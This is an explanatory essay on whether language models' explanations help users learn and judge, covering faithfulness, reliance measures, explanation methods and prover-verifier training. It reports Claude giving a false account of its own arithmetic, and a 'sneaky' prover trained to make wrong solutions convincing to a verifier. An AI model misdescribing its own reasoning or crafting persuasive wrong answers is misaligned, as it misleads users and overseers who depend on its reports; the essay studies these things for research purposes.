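# Explanations from language models: do they help users learn and judge for themselves?

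## What a language model's explanation is, and what it could do for its reader

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that write text using patterns learned from enormous collections of human writing. People consult them about illnesses, contracts, homework and code, and the models usually support their answers with facts, worked steps or some other justification. Researchers call this supporting material an explanation. They are increasingly studying whether such explanations help people learn and judge for themselves, or only make the answer easier to accept.

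Suppose a junior radiologist is looking at a liver scan that shows a large cyst. A language model, given the same scan and short case history, diagnoses hepatic echinococcosis, a tapeworm infection. The model might give the radiologist only that diagnosis, or it might add that smaller cysts lie inside the large one, that the cyst wall has calcified, and that the patient grew up on a sheep farm, all of which fit the infection better than they fit a simple cyst.

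The story is made up, but its comparison comes from a real study. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. One group worked without a model. The others saw output from OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no reasoning, a ranked list of five candidate diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step rationale ending in a diagnosis.

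### Explaining the answer and explaining the model

The remarks about calcification and sheep are reasons to think the diagnosis is correct. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) call this an explanation of the answer, and they do not assume that it describes how the model got there. An explanation of the model would describe what caused it to give that answer. A good textbook could supply the reasons for the diagnosis, though it could not describe what happened inside GPT-4.

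A model's explanation can be useful to a reader even when it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers examined the internal computations of Claude, the company's model, as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. A child could learn addition from that description, although it was a false account of what the model had done.

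Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the process that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing and coherent it seems to a reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against confusing the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the program's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. The judge can't detect the unfaithfulness by reading more carefully, because anyone who understood the program well enough to check the explanation would not have needed it. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that perfect faithfulness is attainable, because every explanation simplifies, and they would rather measure faithfulness by degrees.

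Usefulness is a separate quality. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls it utility and defines it by whether the explanation helps users do what they set out to do, such as decide more accurately. An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly drove its answer, but picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon find the punctuation odd, distrust those answers and score better, although the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

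A reason the model gives, such as that a cyst's wall has calcified, can also be true or false whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. Spitzer and colleagues therefore graded GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations separately, and found that some correct diagnoses came with incorrect explanations.

### Three things an explanation might improve

An explanation could most immediately help its reader with the decision at hand. Suppose the radiologist is about to write "simple cyst", but reads the model's reasons, looks again and changes the report. If the model was right, the patient is better off.

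Explanations may also help users notice wrong answers. Suppose a model gives a radiologist a mistaken diagnosis and cites a calcified wall where the scan shows none. The radiologist can check that claim against the image and catch the error, whereas a diagnosis without reasons would include no such claim to check.

Unaided skill is the benefit that takes longest to appear. It is tested when a similar scan arrives some months later, the model is unavailable, and the radiologist has to recognise the infection alone.

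An explanation can provide one of these benefits without another, partly because people explain things for several purposes. A second paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), draws on psychology to list some of these purposes. People explain things to help a listener make better decisions in future, to let the listener check that the speaker has understood, or to persuade. A very persuasive explanation may leave its reader less inclined to check.

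Professional judgement is the trained ability to decide cases that rules do not settle, to see when advice is wrong, and to answer for the decision. It is relevant here, but not as a fourth benefit. The professions' own documents describe this ability in much the same way. *International Standard on Auditing 200*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), describes professional judgment as applying training, knowledge and experience to reach informed decisions that suit the circumstances of an audit. It pairs this with professional skepticism, which includes a questioning mind and a critical assessment of evidence. *Good medical practice*, the General Medical Council's guidance for British doctors, says it "isn't a set of rules" and that doctors who apply it with judgement should be able to explain and justify what they did.

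*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) distinguishes between two accounting tasks. One is copying the date and amount of a loan from a signed agreement, which anyone can check against the document. The other is deciding whether a manager's email is credible evidence that new financing is coming. Someone has to weigh that source and take responsibility for the conclusion, because a memo can be persuasive without its judgement being well supported.

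So professional judgement draws mostly on the ability to notice wrong answers, and on the unaided skill that makes noticing possible. A correct decision is weak evidence of judgement, because a radiologist who signs whatever an accurate model proposes will be right most of the time without having judged anything. Written reasons may also be able to pass on only part of this ability. *Clinical judgement and the medical profession* (Kienle and Kiene, 2011) counts tacit knowledge, which experts use without being able to spell it out, among the features of medical expertise.

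### How researchers measure each one

Researchers usually measure help with the immediate decision by assisted accuracy, the share of decisions people get right while the AI is helping them. This measure is simple, and it is what a patient would care about. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 medical students. Those who could use ChatGPT ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those who had only traditional resources.

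Better performance with a model's help does not by itself show that users have learned. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists’ Diagnostic Performance*, trainee radiologists went from 48.0% correct to 58.8% after reviewing a model's suggestions for brain tumour cases. The paper describes the models as educational tools as well as decision aids, and they may be, but the trainees had the suggestions available when they reached 58.8%. To show that they learned, a study would have to test them afterwards on scans they read without suggestions.

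To measure whether people notice an AI's wrong answers, researchers need two figures, one for when the AI is right and one for when it is wrong. *From Text to Trust* (2025) measures overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants accept, and underreliance as the share of its right answers that they reject. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

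A single rate of agreement cannot replace the two figures. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. At that same rate of agreement, people get everything right if they override the AI exactly when it is wrong, but only a third right if they override it only when it is correct.

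Even the split figures don't show whether the model changed a doctor's mind. Spitzer and colleagues count a doctor as adhering to the model whenever the two diagnoses match, even if the doctor would have made the same diagnosis anyway. Many experiments therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, then let them revise it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found this two-step procedure in 20 of them. It lets researchers identify people who switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and people who kept a right answer when the AI's was wrong. But it also makes people think before they see the advice, which ordinary chatbot use seldom does. Twenty of the 22 experiments also relied on novices, so their results provide little direct evidence about professionals.

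*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes two problems. A person may misjudge how often the AI is right, in which case publishing its track record might help. Or a person may know the track record and still be unable to tell which answers are right. Only the second problem requires explanations to differ in some way between right and wrong answers.

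Measuring unaided skill requires a different study design. Researchers test people without the AI, let them use it for a while, then take it away and test them again. Learning is the gain between the two tests. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes it as K₁ − K₀, where K₀ is what a person can do unaided at the start and K₁ is what the same person can do unaided afterwards. Assisted performance, which is how well the person does with the AI's help, can rise even when this gain is zero or negative. A comparison group matters too, because people improve with practice even without a model.

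Fan wants the last test to cover retention over time and problems that people have not met before, since someone may remember a worked answer for an hour without being able to use the method on anything new. In their review of the evidence, *When AI performs, what remains?*, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) point out that a low score on a test given as soon as the AI is removed may partly reflect lost motivation or the sudden change in working conditions.

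### Accuracy can rise while error detection falls

For a task with two possible answers, assisted accuracy follows from three numbers:

team accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the AI's accuracy, a is the share of its right advice that the person accepts, and r is the share of its wrong advice that the person rejects. The first product is the share of cases where the AI is right and the person accepts its advice. The second is the share where the AI is wrong and the person rejects its advice. When there are only two options, rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one. Diagnosis usually has more than two, so a doctor who rejects one wrong disease can still choose another wrong one.

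Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, so p = 0.80. Without explanations people accept 80% of its right advice and reject 40% of its wrong advice. Explanations make the advice more convincing across the board, and a rises to 0.90 while r drops to 0.20. These numbers are inventions for the sake of illustration. Over 100 cases they give:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
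| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 72 | 76 |

Team accuracy rises from 0.72 to 0.76, but error detection falls by half. In an experiment that reported only accuracy, this would look like a success, even though accepting everything would have scored 0.80.

Whether this shift is a success depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The explanations prevent eight mistaken rejections and add four mistaken acceptances, so if accepting a wrong answer does more than twice the harm of rejecting a right one, people were better off without them. It also depends on how often the AI is right. With the same a and r but an AI that is right only half the time, accuracy would fall from 0.60 to 0.55. The shift would leave accuracy unchanged if the AI were right two-thirds of the time.

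Explanations can raise users' overall accuracy while making them less likely to reject wrong answers. Kim and colleagues gave people two-option factual questions, chosen so that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer them correctly, and arranged for half of the model's answers to be wrong. When the answers came without links to sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and lowered rejection of wrong ones from 21.8% to 17.2%. Because half of the model's answers were right, users' overall accuracy is the average of these two rates, which rose from 44.5% to 47.7%.

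### Three views

People who study or use language models mostly take one of three positions on what explanations are good for. Some think explanations help users learn, because a user who sees why an answer is correct can check it and reason better about later cases, which strengthens professional judgement. Others think proven accuracy is what matters, so users should follow a model with a good enough record on similar cases whether or not it gives reasons. A third group thinks explanations do teach, but only when users still have to do the thinking.

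## How language models are made to explain their answers

Developers produce explanations in several quite different ways, though all three views treat them as one kind of thing. A school maths problem from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows the differences. Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. How old is the father? Shawna is 9, so her father is 45.

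### Highlighting the words that mattered

One of the older methods adds no sentences at all. An input highlight marks the words in a question that most affected the model's answer, for instance by shading them. The simplest way to find those words is to delete them one at a time and see how much the output changes:

score of a word = P(answer, given the whole question) − P(answer, given the question without that word)

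P is the probability that the model assigns to its original answer. Suppose a model gives 45 a probability of 0.90. Removing "five" from the question lowers this to 0.10, so "five" scores 0.80. Removing "currently", which appears in OpenAI's version of the question, lowers it only to 0.89, so "currently" scores 0.01. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is what one would hope for. The display would shade "five", "three" and "3" and leave "currently" plain.

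Sun describes several other ways to score words. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if those numbers shifted slightly. LIME makes many altered copies of the question with words missing, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results in which each word's weight is its score. Shapley methods use a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among the members of a team. They add the words to an empty question one by one, note how much each word changes the output, and average that word's effect over every possible order.

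These methods vary a lot in how much computation they need. OpenAI's question has 29 words, so deleting each in turn takes 29 extra runs of the model. An exact Shapley score requires running the model on every possible selection of words, more than 500 million in all, so programs estimate the score from a sample. Gradient methods are quick, but they need access to the model's internals, which companies with closed models don't give to outsiders.

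Highlights show which words mattered, but not what the model did with them. The same three numbers could be highlighted whether the model multiplied them correctly or mixed them up, and the highlights wouldn't show a child how to start the problem. Some versions therefore score pairs of words or phrases, and might link "three times as old as Aliya" to "Aliya is 3". Deleting words can also produce strange sentences, such as "Shawna's father is times as old as Shawna", and a model's reaction to these may tell us little about how it handles normal ones.

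### Reasoning before the answer, and reasons after it

Most explanations people get from chatbots are ordinary sentences, and it matters whether the model writes them before or after its answer. Let x be the question, e the explanation and y the answer. The symbol ~ means the model samples the text on the left from the probabilities on the right, and the bar | means "given".

Chain of thought: e ~ p(e | x), then y ~ p(y | x, e)

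Post-hoc explanation: y ~ p(y | x), then e ~ p(e | x, y)

With a chain of thought, the model writes its steps before its answer. It might write that Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9, and the 9 is then part of the text it uses to work out the father's age. Sun notes that researchers introduced the technique mainly to make models more accurate, and that its use as an explanation was a by-product. Writing the steps takes more time and money. The steps can also mislead, since the model may in effect have reached 45 before writing them, in which case they played no part in producing the answer. Researchers test for this by altering the steps and checking whether the answer changes.

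A post-hoc explanation starts from an answer that is already fixed. The second formula shows why a model can justify any answer this way. When the model writes e, it takes y as given, just as it takes the question as given, and nothing it writes can change y. It produces text that would plausibly follow that question and that answer. If the answer is 75, a passage that arrives at 75 is a very plausible continuation, and such a passage nearly always exists. OpenAI published an example: Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15, so her father is 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, but the first 5 should be a 3.

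OpenAI had trained the model that wrote this to make wrong solutions convincing, but an ordinary model defending the answer 75 could write the same two lines. Chatbots sometimes take back a wrong answer when a user asks them to explain it, but they have then answered the question again without justifying the old answer.

Post-hoc explanations are easy to produce and work for any answer, including one that came from somewhere else. A user who reads an answer and then types "why?" is asking for one. Sun describes two attempts to tie such explanations more closely to what drove the answer, both using highlights as a guide. One, G-TEx, builds the highlighted words into the model's training. The other, CLUE, is for fact-checking and steers the model, as it writes, towards passages of evidence that agree or conflict, so that the explanation can point to the source of the model's uncertainty. Human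 raters generally found the resulting explanations less repetitive and more helpful, but their ratings didn't measure whether anyone checked facts better.

### Reasoning models and the summaries users see

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually by rewarding it when its final answer is right. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning. This would give users more working to inspect than they have ever had, but they can seldom read it because the largest American companies show only a summary or nothing.

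OpenAI does not release its hosted models' raw reasoning, and gives developers a summary only if they request one. Its documentation includes an example in which a model is asked, "What is the capital of France?" According to the summary, the model considered adding "just a hint" of the city's charm to its reply, but the answer is a single plain sentence that leaves this out.

In 2025, Anthropic returned the full reasoning of Claude Sonnet 3.7, but it switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models. Anthropic says it summarises the reasoning to prevent misuse. *Thinking*, its current guide for developers, lists no setting that returns the raw text. A different model writes the summaries, and on the newest Claude models even these are hidden unless the developer turns them on. Developers pay for the full reasoning whether or not they see a summary. Some models may also refuse to print their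 internal reasoning in the answer when asked.

Google's *Gemini thinking* likewise describes "thought summaries" of the model's raw thoughts. Models that people can download and run themselves are the main exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers one such family, which outputs its full reasoning.

A summary is easier to read than the reasoning behind it, but it can leave out something useful. Suppose a model working out the age of Shawna's father first tries 5 × 3 = 15, notices that it has used Aliya's age instead of Shawna's, and starts again. A summary might give only 3 × 3 = 9 and 5 × 9 = 45. The false start would have shown a learner where the problem is easy to get wrong, but someone who sees only the summary can't know it is missing. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, left the leading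 closed models out of their comparison of reasoning texts because they did not think it fair to compare summaries written afterwards with reasoning a model had actually used.

The worked solution in a reasoning model's visible answer deserves the same caution. The model writes it after the hidden reasoning, usually once it has settled on an answer. The solution is therefore closer to a post-hoc explanation than to a chain of thought, although the model can draw on its earlier reasoning.

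### Citing sources

So far, the question has contained everything the reader needs. Suppose instead that the model has to look up Aliya's age, and gives the answer 45 with a link to a school register. The reader can then check part of the answer against a source the model didn't write.

Systems that cite sources commonly use retrieval-augmented generation. A search program finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer from these passages and links to the ones it used. Researchers check whether every statement has a citation and whether the cited passages are enough to support it.

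Language models' citations are often unreliable, and *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) reviews the common failures. A model may invent a source, cite a real one that does not support the claim, or combine several sources into a conclusion that none of them reaches. A link to a whole paper is also hard to use when the claim rests on one sentence. In the school example, the register may be real but list a different Aliya. Citations also mostly support facts, so even the right register couldn't show that the father's age depends on Shawna's age and not on Aliya's directly.

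PaperTrail is a finer-grained form of citation for people who ask questions about scientific papers. It splits the papers and the model's answer into separate claims, matches them, and marks the claims in the answer that have no support. It also marks claims in the papers that the answer left out, which an ordinary citation cannot do. But PaperTrail uses a language model to extract the claims, so the check partly depends on the technology it is checking.

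The main drawback is that the reader has to open the source and find the passage. A more detailed display can add to that work. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested their display with 26 researchers, who liked the idea but found the screen cluttered.

### Comparing with another answer, or another question

A contrastive explanation gives reasons why an answer is better than a particular alternative. The imaginary radiologist's model gave one when its reasons fitted a tapeworm infection better than a simple cyst. In the problem about Shawna's father, a user might ask why the answer is 45 and not 15. The explanation would be that 15 is five times Aliya's age, but the father is five times as old as Shawna.

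This comparison addresses one mistake that an ordinary worked solution would pass over, but it only helps a reader who made that mistake or was tempted to. Someone who got 75 needs a different comparison. The system therefore has to ask what the reader was thinking or guess, and it fails if it guesses badly. Comparing 45 with an absurd answer such as 2 would make 45 look good but teach readers little.

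A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the question that would change the answer. In a word problem about ages, for example, the father would be 60 if Aliya were 4. A program can find such changes by running the model again on altered questions, which takes extra computing. The model can instead state what it would have answered, which takes less computing but may be wrong. Either way, the user can check the explanation by asking the model the altered question, so it is easier for an ordinary person to test than most other explanations of a model's behaviour.

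Many changes to the input would alter a model's answer, and the one an explanation gives may be useless. A rejected loan applicant, for example, gains little from learning that the model would have approved someone ten years younger.

### Training a model to write solutions that others can check

A developer can also train the model to write clearer solutions to begin with. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers to school maths problems. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. According to OpenAI, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging these solutions as in judging those from less heavily trained models.

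The researchers' remedy was a game between two models from the GPT-4 family. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier, which had about a thousandth of the prover's initial training computation, judges whether they are correct. If such a weak model can tell good solutions from bad ones, a hurried person may be able to as well. Each round went like this:

1. The prover writes many solutions to problems whose answers the researchers know. Some of the solutions contain mistakes.
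2. The researchers train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
3. They train the prover in two roles, which its instructions assign. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. They add the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the verifier's training material and begin again.

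A trick that fools the verifier in one round is therefore less likely to work in the next. In the first round, the sneaky prover's solution to the Shawna problem included the error 5 × 9 = 36, which anyone who knows the five times table can catch. By the third round, it was producing the version that ends in 75, which has correct arithmetic but is based on a misreading of the question.

The reward in step 3 needed some care. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch of solutions to the problem:

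reward = s × V′ if V′ is above zero, and −1 otherwise

Here s is +1 if the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and −1 if it doesn't. A correct solution from the helpful prover still gets −1 if the verifier finds it less convincing than average. The game went worse when the researchers put correctness first. The two provers then quickly developed different styles, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier could score well by recognising the style, without learning to find mistakes.

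The verifier's size also mattered. When the verifier was ten times smaller, training became unstable and the solutions turned into gibberish. A verifier as large as the prover did not get harder to fool from round to round.

For the main human test, the researchers recruited 75 people and gave them 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. They excluded four people who did no better than chance, which left nearly 16,000 judgements. As the helpful prover's training went on, people judged its solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they did as well as they had with the original model's solutions, and the trained prover solved many more problems than the original model.

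The evidence that the sneaky prover learned to fool humans as well as the verifier is much weaker. People caught fewer of the errors from later rounds, but the result comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected it.

The helpful prover, which was trained to write readable solutions, gained about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. The method needs problems with known answers, and the researchers tried it on only one set of problems, which was fairly easy. They tested whether people could judge the solutions, but not whether anyone learned from them.

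### Does readable reasoning have to cost accuracy?

Kirchner and colleagues thought they might be overestimating the legibility tax, because the same text had to help the model find the answer and help a reader check it. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) separated these tasks. They trained one model, the solver, only to get answers right, and then trained a second, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a small verifier could check.

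The solver got 57.0% of a set of maths problems right, and its translated solutions were right for 56.9%. A model trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game got only 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this comparison may be a little unfair, since their version of the ordinary game didn't let the model reason before writing its proof. They also ran no tests with people, so they base their claim that the translations are easier to read on their own inspection and the verifier's scores.

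A translator of this kind writes post-hoc explanations, because it is meant to keep the solver's answer, and it did so 99.8% of the time. This again raises the worry that a model could justify any answer, right or wrong. The reward partly guards against this by penalizing the translator when it makes a solution with a wrong answer more convincing than average. But the translator isn't told which answers are wrong, so it can only write less convincingly where it has detected some sign of an error.

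*Neural Interactive Proofs* finds important theoretical limitations in the form of the game that Kirchner and colleagues used. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) examines what happens to reasoning when developers reward a model only for correct answers, as they commonly do for reasoning models. Such training neither rewards nor penalizes the wording of the steps, so the wording can drift. Users already complain about this in ordinary output. One program that translates "Claudish", the house style of Anthropic's models, turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge".

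Sullivan and Koller measure drift as the distance between the probabilities of a model's text, including its answers, and those of human text. They prove that training on correct answers alone allows unlimited drift, while training a model to imitate example texts does not. They also prove that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. They conclude that keeping reasoning readable at the frontier requires developers to give up some performance.

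The proof supports less than that. The measure includes the answers, so a model that gave the right answer more reliably than people do would count as having drifted, even if all its reasoning were normal. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift could all be in the answers, but respond that on a problem people can't solve, normal human reasoning leads to wrong answers, so a model that reasoned the same way and then gave the right answer would have to mean something else by the words. That seems fair for very hard problems, but much less so for a school sum or a routine contract. They also don't establish how much drift useful training needs, which a developer would want to know.

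There is some practical evidence of a trade-off between readable reasoning and performance. Sullivan and Koller recount that when the Chinese company DeepSeek penalized a reasoning model for mixing English and Chinese, its reasoning became more readable but its performance got worse. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for correctness alone lowered readability scores by 2.1 points, while training for faithfulness raised them by 1.5. These changes are small, and another language model did the scoring.

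In a test closer to teaching, Roytburg and colleagues took about 84,000 reasoning texts from 12 open models, gave gradually longer portions to two much weaker models, and recorded how often the weaker models then reached the right answer. Texts from more accurate models tended to help less, but the correlation was modest (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, ranked eleventh for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, third for accuracy, ranked first. A strong model's reasoning can therefore help a weaker reader, but the readers here were programs, and long, repetitive texts that suited them might exhaust a person.

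This evidence suggests that letting a model reason in any form and write a separate explanation for people is more promising than making one text serve both purposes. The companies' reasoning summaries are already separate from the reasoning itself, but Anthropic describes its summaries as preserving the key ideas, which is a less demanding aim than letting a reader find a mistake.

The methods compare as follows:

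| Method | What it explains | What the reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Input highlights | Which words affected the model's output | Whether those words should matter |
| Chain of thought | The answer, and also the model if the steps really led to it | Each step |
| Post-hoc explanation | The answer | Each reason, against the question or other evidence |
| Reasoning summary | The model's reasoning, in shortened form | The steps it includes, but not what it leaves out |
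| Cited sources | Where the facts in the answer come from | Whether the source exists and supports the claim |
| Contrastive explanation | Why the answer is better than one alternative | Whether the stated difference holds |
| Counterfactual explanation | How a changed question would change the answer | The model's answer to the changed question |
| Prover-verifier training | The answer, in steps a weaker model can judge | Each step, with less effort |

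## The case that explanations build learning and judgement

People who think explanations help users learn expect them to help with later cases too. Suppose the junior radiologist has read the model's reasons for diagnosing a tapeworm infection in the liver, and the next patient has a cyst in the lung. Nobody has tested the model on lungs, so if the radiologist consults it, he or she has to judge whether its answer is any good. The model's reasons for the liver diagnosis might help with that in a way the diagnosis alone can't.

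The argument has four premises:

1. Professionals meet cases unlike any on which the model has a tested record.
2. Handling these cases well takes an understanding of why answers are right, and a supply of right answers is not enough.
3. People gain this understanding from reasons that they can apply to new cases.
4. A language model can supply such reasons at the moment a professional needs them.

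Holders of this view conclude that professionals who read a model's explanations will come to understand more, and will judge unfamiliar cases better.

Few people would dispute that AI tools are sometimes used on cases they weren't tested on. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends that developers describe their clinical studies fully enough for doctors to spot groups of patients on whom the software is untested or unreliable. A doctor may also know something about a patient that nobody entered into the software. Using AI in such cases can do real damage. Fan cites field experiments in which AI improved people's work on tasks within its abilities and worsened it on tasks beyond them. Those who trust proven accuracy answer that wider testing will make such cases rarer.

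### Knowing that something is so and understanding why

People learn much of what they know by being told it, which philosophers call testimony. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills discusses a woman who comes to believe that eating meat is wrong because a trustworthy friend tells her so. If the friend is right, the woman may well know that it is wrong. But she can't say why, and she would have to ask her friend again to find out whether eating fish is wrong too.

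Hills describes understanding why something is true as a set of abilities. Someone who understands can follow another person's explanation, put it in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in a similar but not identical case. A radiologist who simply takes a reliable model's word for a liver diagnosis doesn't gain these abilities, and would have to ask the model again about the lung.

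If understanding includes the ability to handle similar cases, then it is almost true by definition that handling them takes understanding. But it remains open whether professionals need understanding they can put into words. An experienced radiologist may recognise an infection at a glance, through tacit knowledge. The need for understanding that can be put into words therefore seems clearest for novices, and for cases unusual enough that experts have to stop and reason.

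Linda Zagzebski argues in *On Epistemology* (2009) that one person can't give another understanding in the way they can give knowledge, which is more difficult to reconcile with this view. On Zagzebski's account, a good teacher can only set up the conditions in which a student may reach understanding. That looks too strict for easy cases. Someone who hears that a shop is shut because of a public holiday understands at once, and will expect the bank to be shut too. But the explanation works because the listener already knows how public holidays work, and a junior professional often lacks that sort of background.

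### What research on learning supports

Psychologists have mostly studied how reasons produce understanding by having students supply the reasons themselves, which they call self-explanation. *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) describes an earlier experiment in which eight college students studied physics problems printed with their solutions. The four who did best on a later test averaged 82% correct and had given about 15 explanations per example while studying. The other four averaged 46% and had given about three. This did not show that explaining helped, since more able students may explain more.

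Chi and colleagues asked 14 eighth-graders to explain each sentence of a 101-sentence passage about blood circulation, while 10 others read the passage twice. Both groups took a test before and after, and could look back at the passage during the second test. Scores rose by 32 percentage points among the pupils who explained and by 22 among those who reread. On the harder questions, which required pupils to work out something the passage did not state, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points.

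One pupil's remark shows how this might work. The passage describes a wall called the septum that divides the heart in two, with one side pumping blood to the lungs and the other to the rest of the body. The pupil added that the wall is there "so that the blood doesn't get mixed up". One of the harder questions was why a hole in the septum would make the body's oxygen supply less efficient. Someone who has worked out what the wall is for can answer that, and the argument depends on learners being able to apply their understanding to a new case in this way.

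The experiment was small, and the pupils who explained spent about two hours on the passage while the others spent about one, so some of the difference may come from the extra time. But most later research also finds that explaining helps. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) summarises a meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues, which pooled experiments that prompted students to explain. The average benefit was 0.79 standard deviations for studying a text, 0.48 for solving problems and 0.36 for studying worked examples. At least in mathematics, there is much less evidence that the benefit lasts or appears in ordinary classrooms.

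In all these experiments the learner produced the reasons, whereas a chatbot's user receives them. Research on worked examples comes a little closer to this because someone else supplies the solution. Beginners who study worked examples usually learn more than beginners who only solve problems, probably because searching for a method leaves them little attention for how it works. *Accounting for Beneficial Effects of Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving* reviews eight studies that added examples to computer tutors that already gave hints and feedback on each step. The examples helped, mainly by cutting the teaching time students needed. But a worked example can leave out the reasons. Readers of the physics book in the earlier experiment were told to treat a knot as the body on which the forces act, but not why.

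Research on feedback gives this view its most direct support. Van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen (2015) pooled 40 studies of computer-based feedback in *Effects of Feedback in a Computer-Based Learning Environment on Students' Learning Outcomes*. Feedback that included an explanation had an average effect of 0.49 standard deviations, compared with 0.32 for giving only the correct answer and 0.05 for telling students only whether they were right. However, the students had already attempted the question, which many chatbot users have not done.

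Telling learners what to change can also work better than prompting them to reflect. Fan describes a semester-long trial in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback on their work. The odds that students revised their work were nearly three times as high when the feedback told them what to change as when it only prompted them to reflect, and a mixture of the two did better still. Novices often couldn't act on the reflective prompts. This is a reason not to assume that more effort always means more learning, but students who revise one piece of work may still be unable to do the next one alone.

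### Reasons at the moment of need

Textbooks leave out most of the reasons a reader could want. Chi and colleagues picked the passage on circulation from a highly rated book, yet it gave the function of only 11 of the 22 parts it covered. They thought filling all such gaps was hopeless, because a text that spelled out every relationship would be absurdly long.

A language model can explain the particular point a reader doesn't understand. A pupil may read that valves stop blood flowing backwards in veins and wonder why the pulmonary vein has none, which the passage doesn't explain. If the pupil asks, the model can explain that the heart is so close to the lungs that it can push blood round that short circuit hard enough to stop it flowing back. The radiologist could likewise ask, with the scan still open, why a calcified wall points to a tapeworm and whether it would do so in the lung. A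 senior colleague could also answer, but may not be available.

This advantage depends on the reasons being true. A radiologist who learned from an incorrect explanation, even one attached to a correct diagnosis, would apply the same faulty reasoning to later patients. The reader also has to know what to ask, and a pupil who never notices the missing valve won't ask about it.

### Giving reasons, answering for decisions and training successors

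Professionals need to know the reasons for an answer even when it is right, because other people are entitled to an explanation. Under the General Medical Council's guidance, British doctors should be able to explain and justify what they did. The American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct* require lawyers to explain a matter well enough for the client to make informed decisions. Under *International Standard on Auditing 230*, auditors must keep records that would let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand their significant judgements. Recording only that a model recommended a decision would not satisfy any of these duties.

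An auditor or doctor could meet the duty to write reasons down by pasting the model's reasons into the file, but might then be unable to answer a follow-up question from a client, a patient or a court. Because professionals must also answer for their decisions, they need reasons that they can defend without the model's help.

They also have to train their successors, who have traditionally learned by doing the routine work. Fan cites economists who worry that automating entry-level tasks will remove the way juniors pick up tacit skill, and early evidence that firms adopting AI hire fewer juniors. A model that explains each case might replace some of this apprenticeship, but probably not all of it, because written explanations convey tacit skill poorly.

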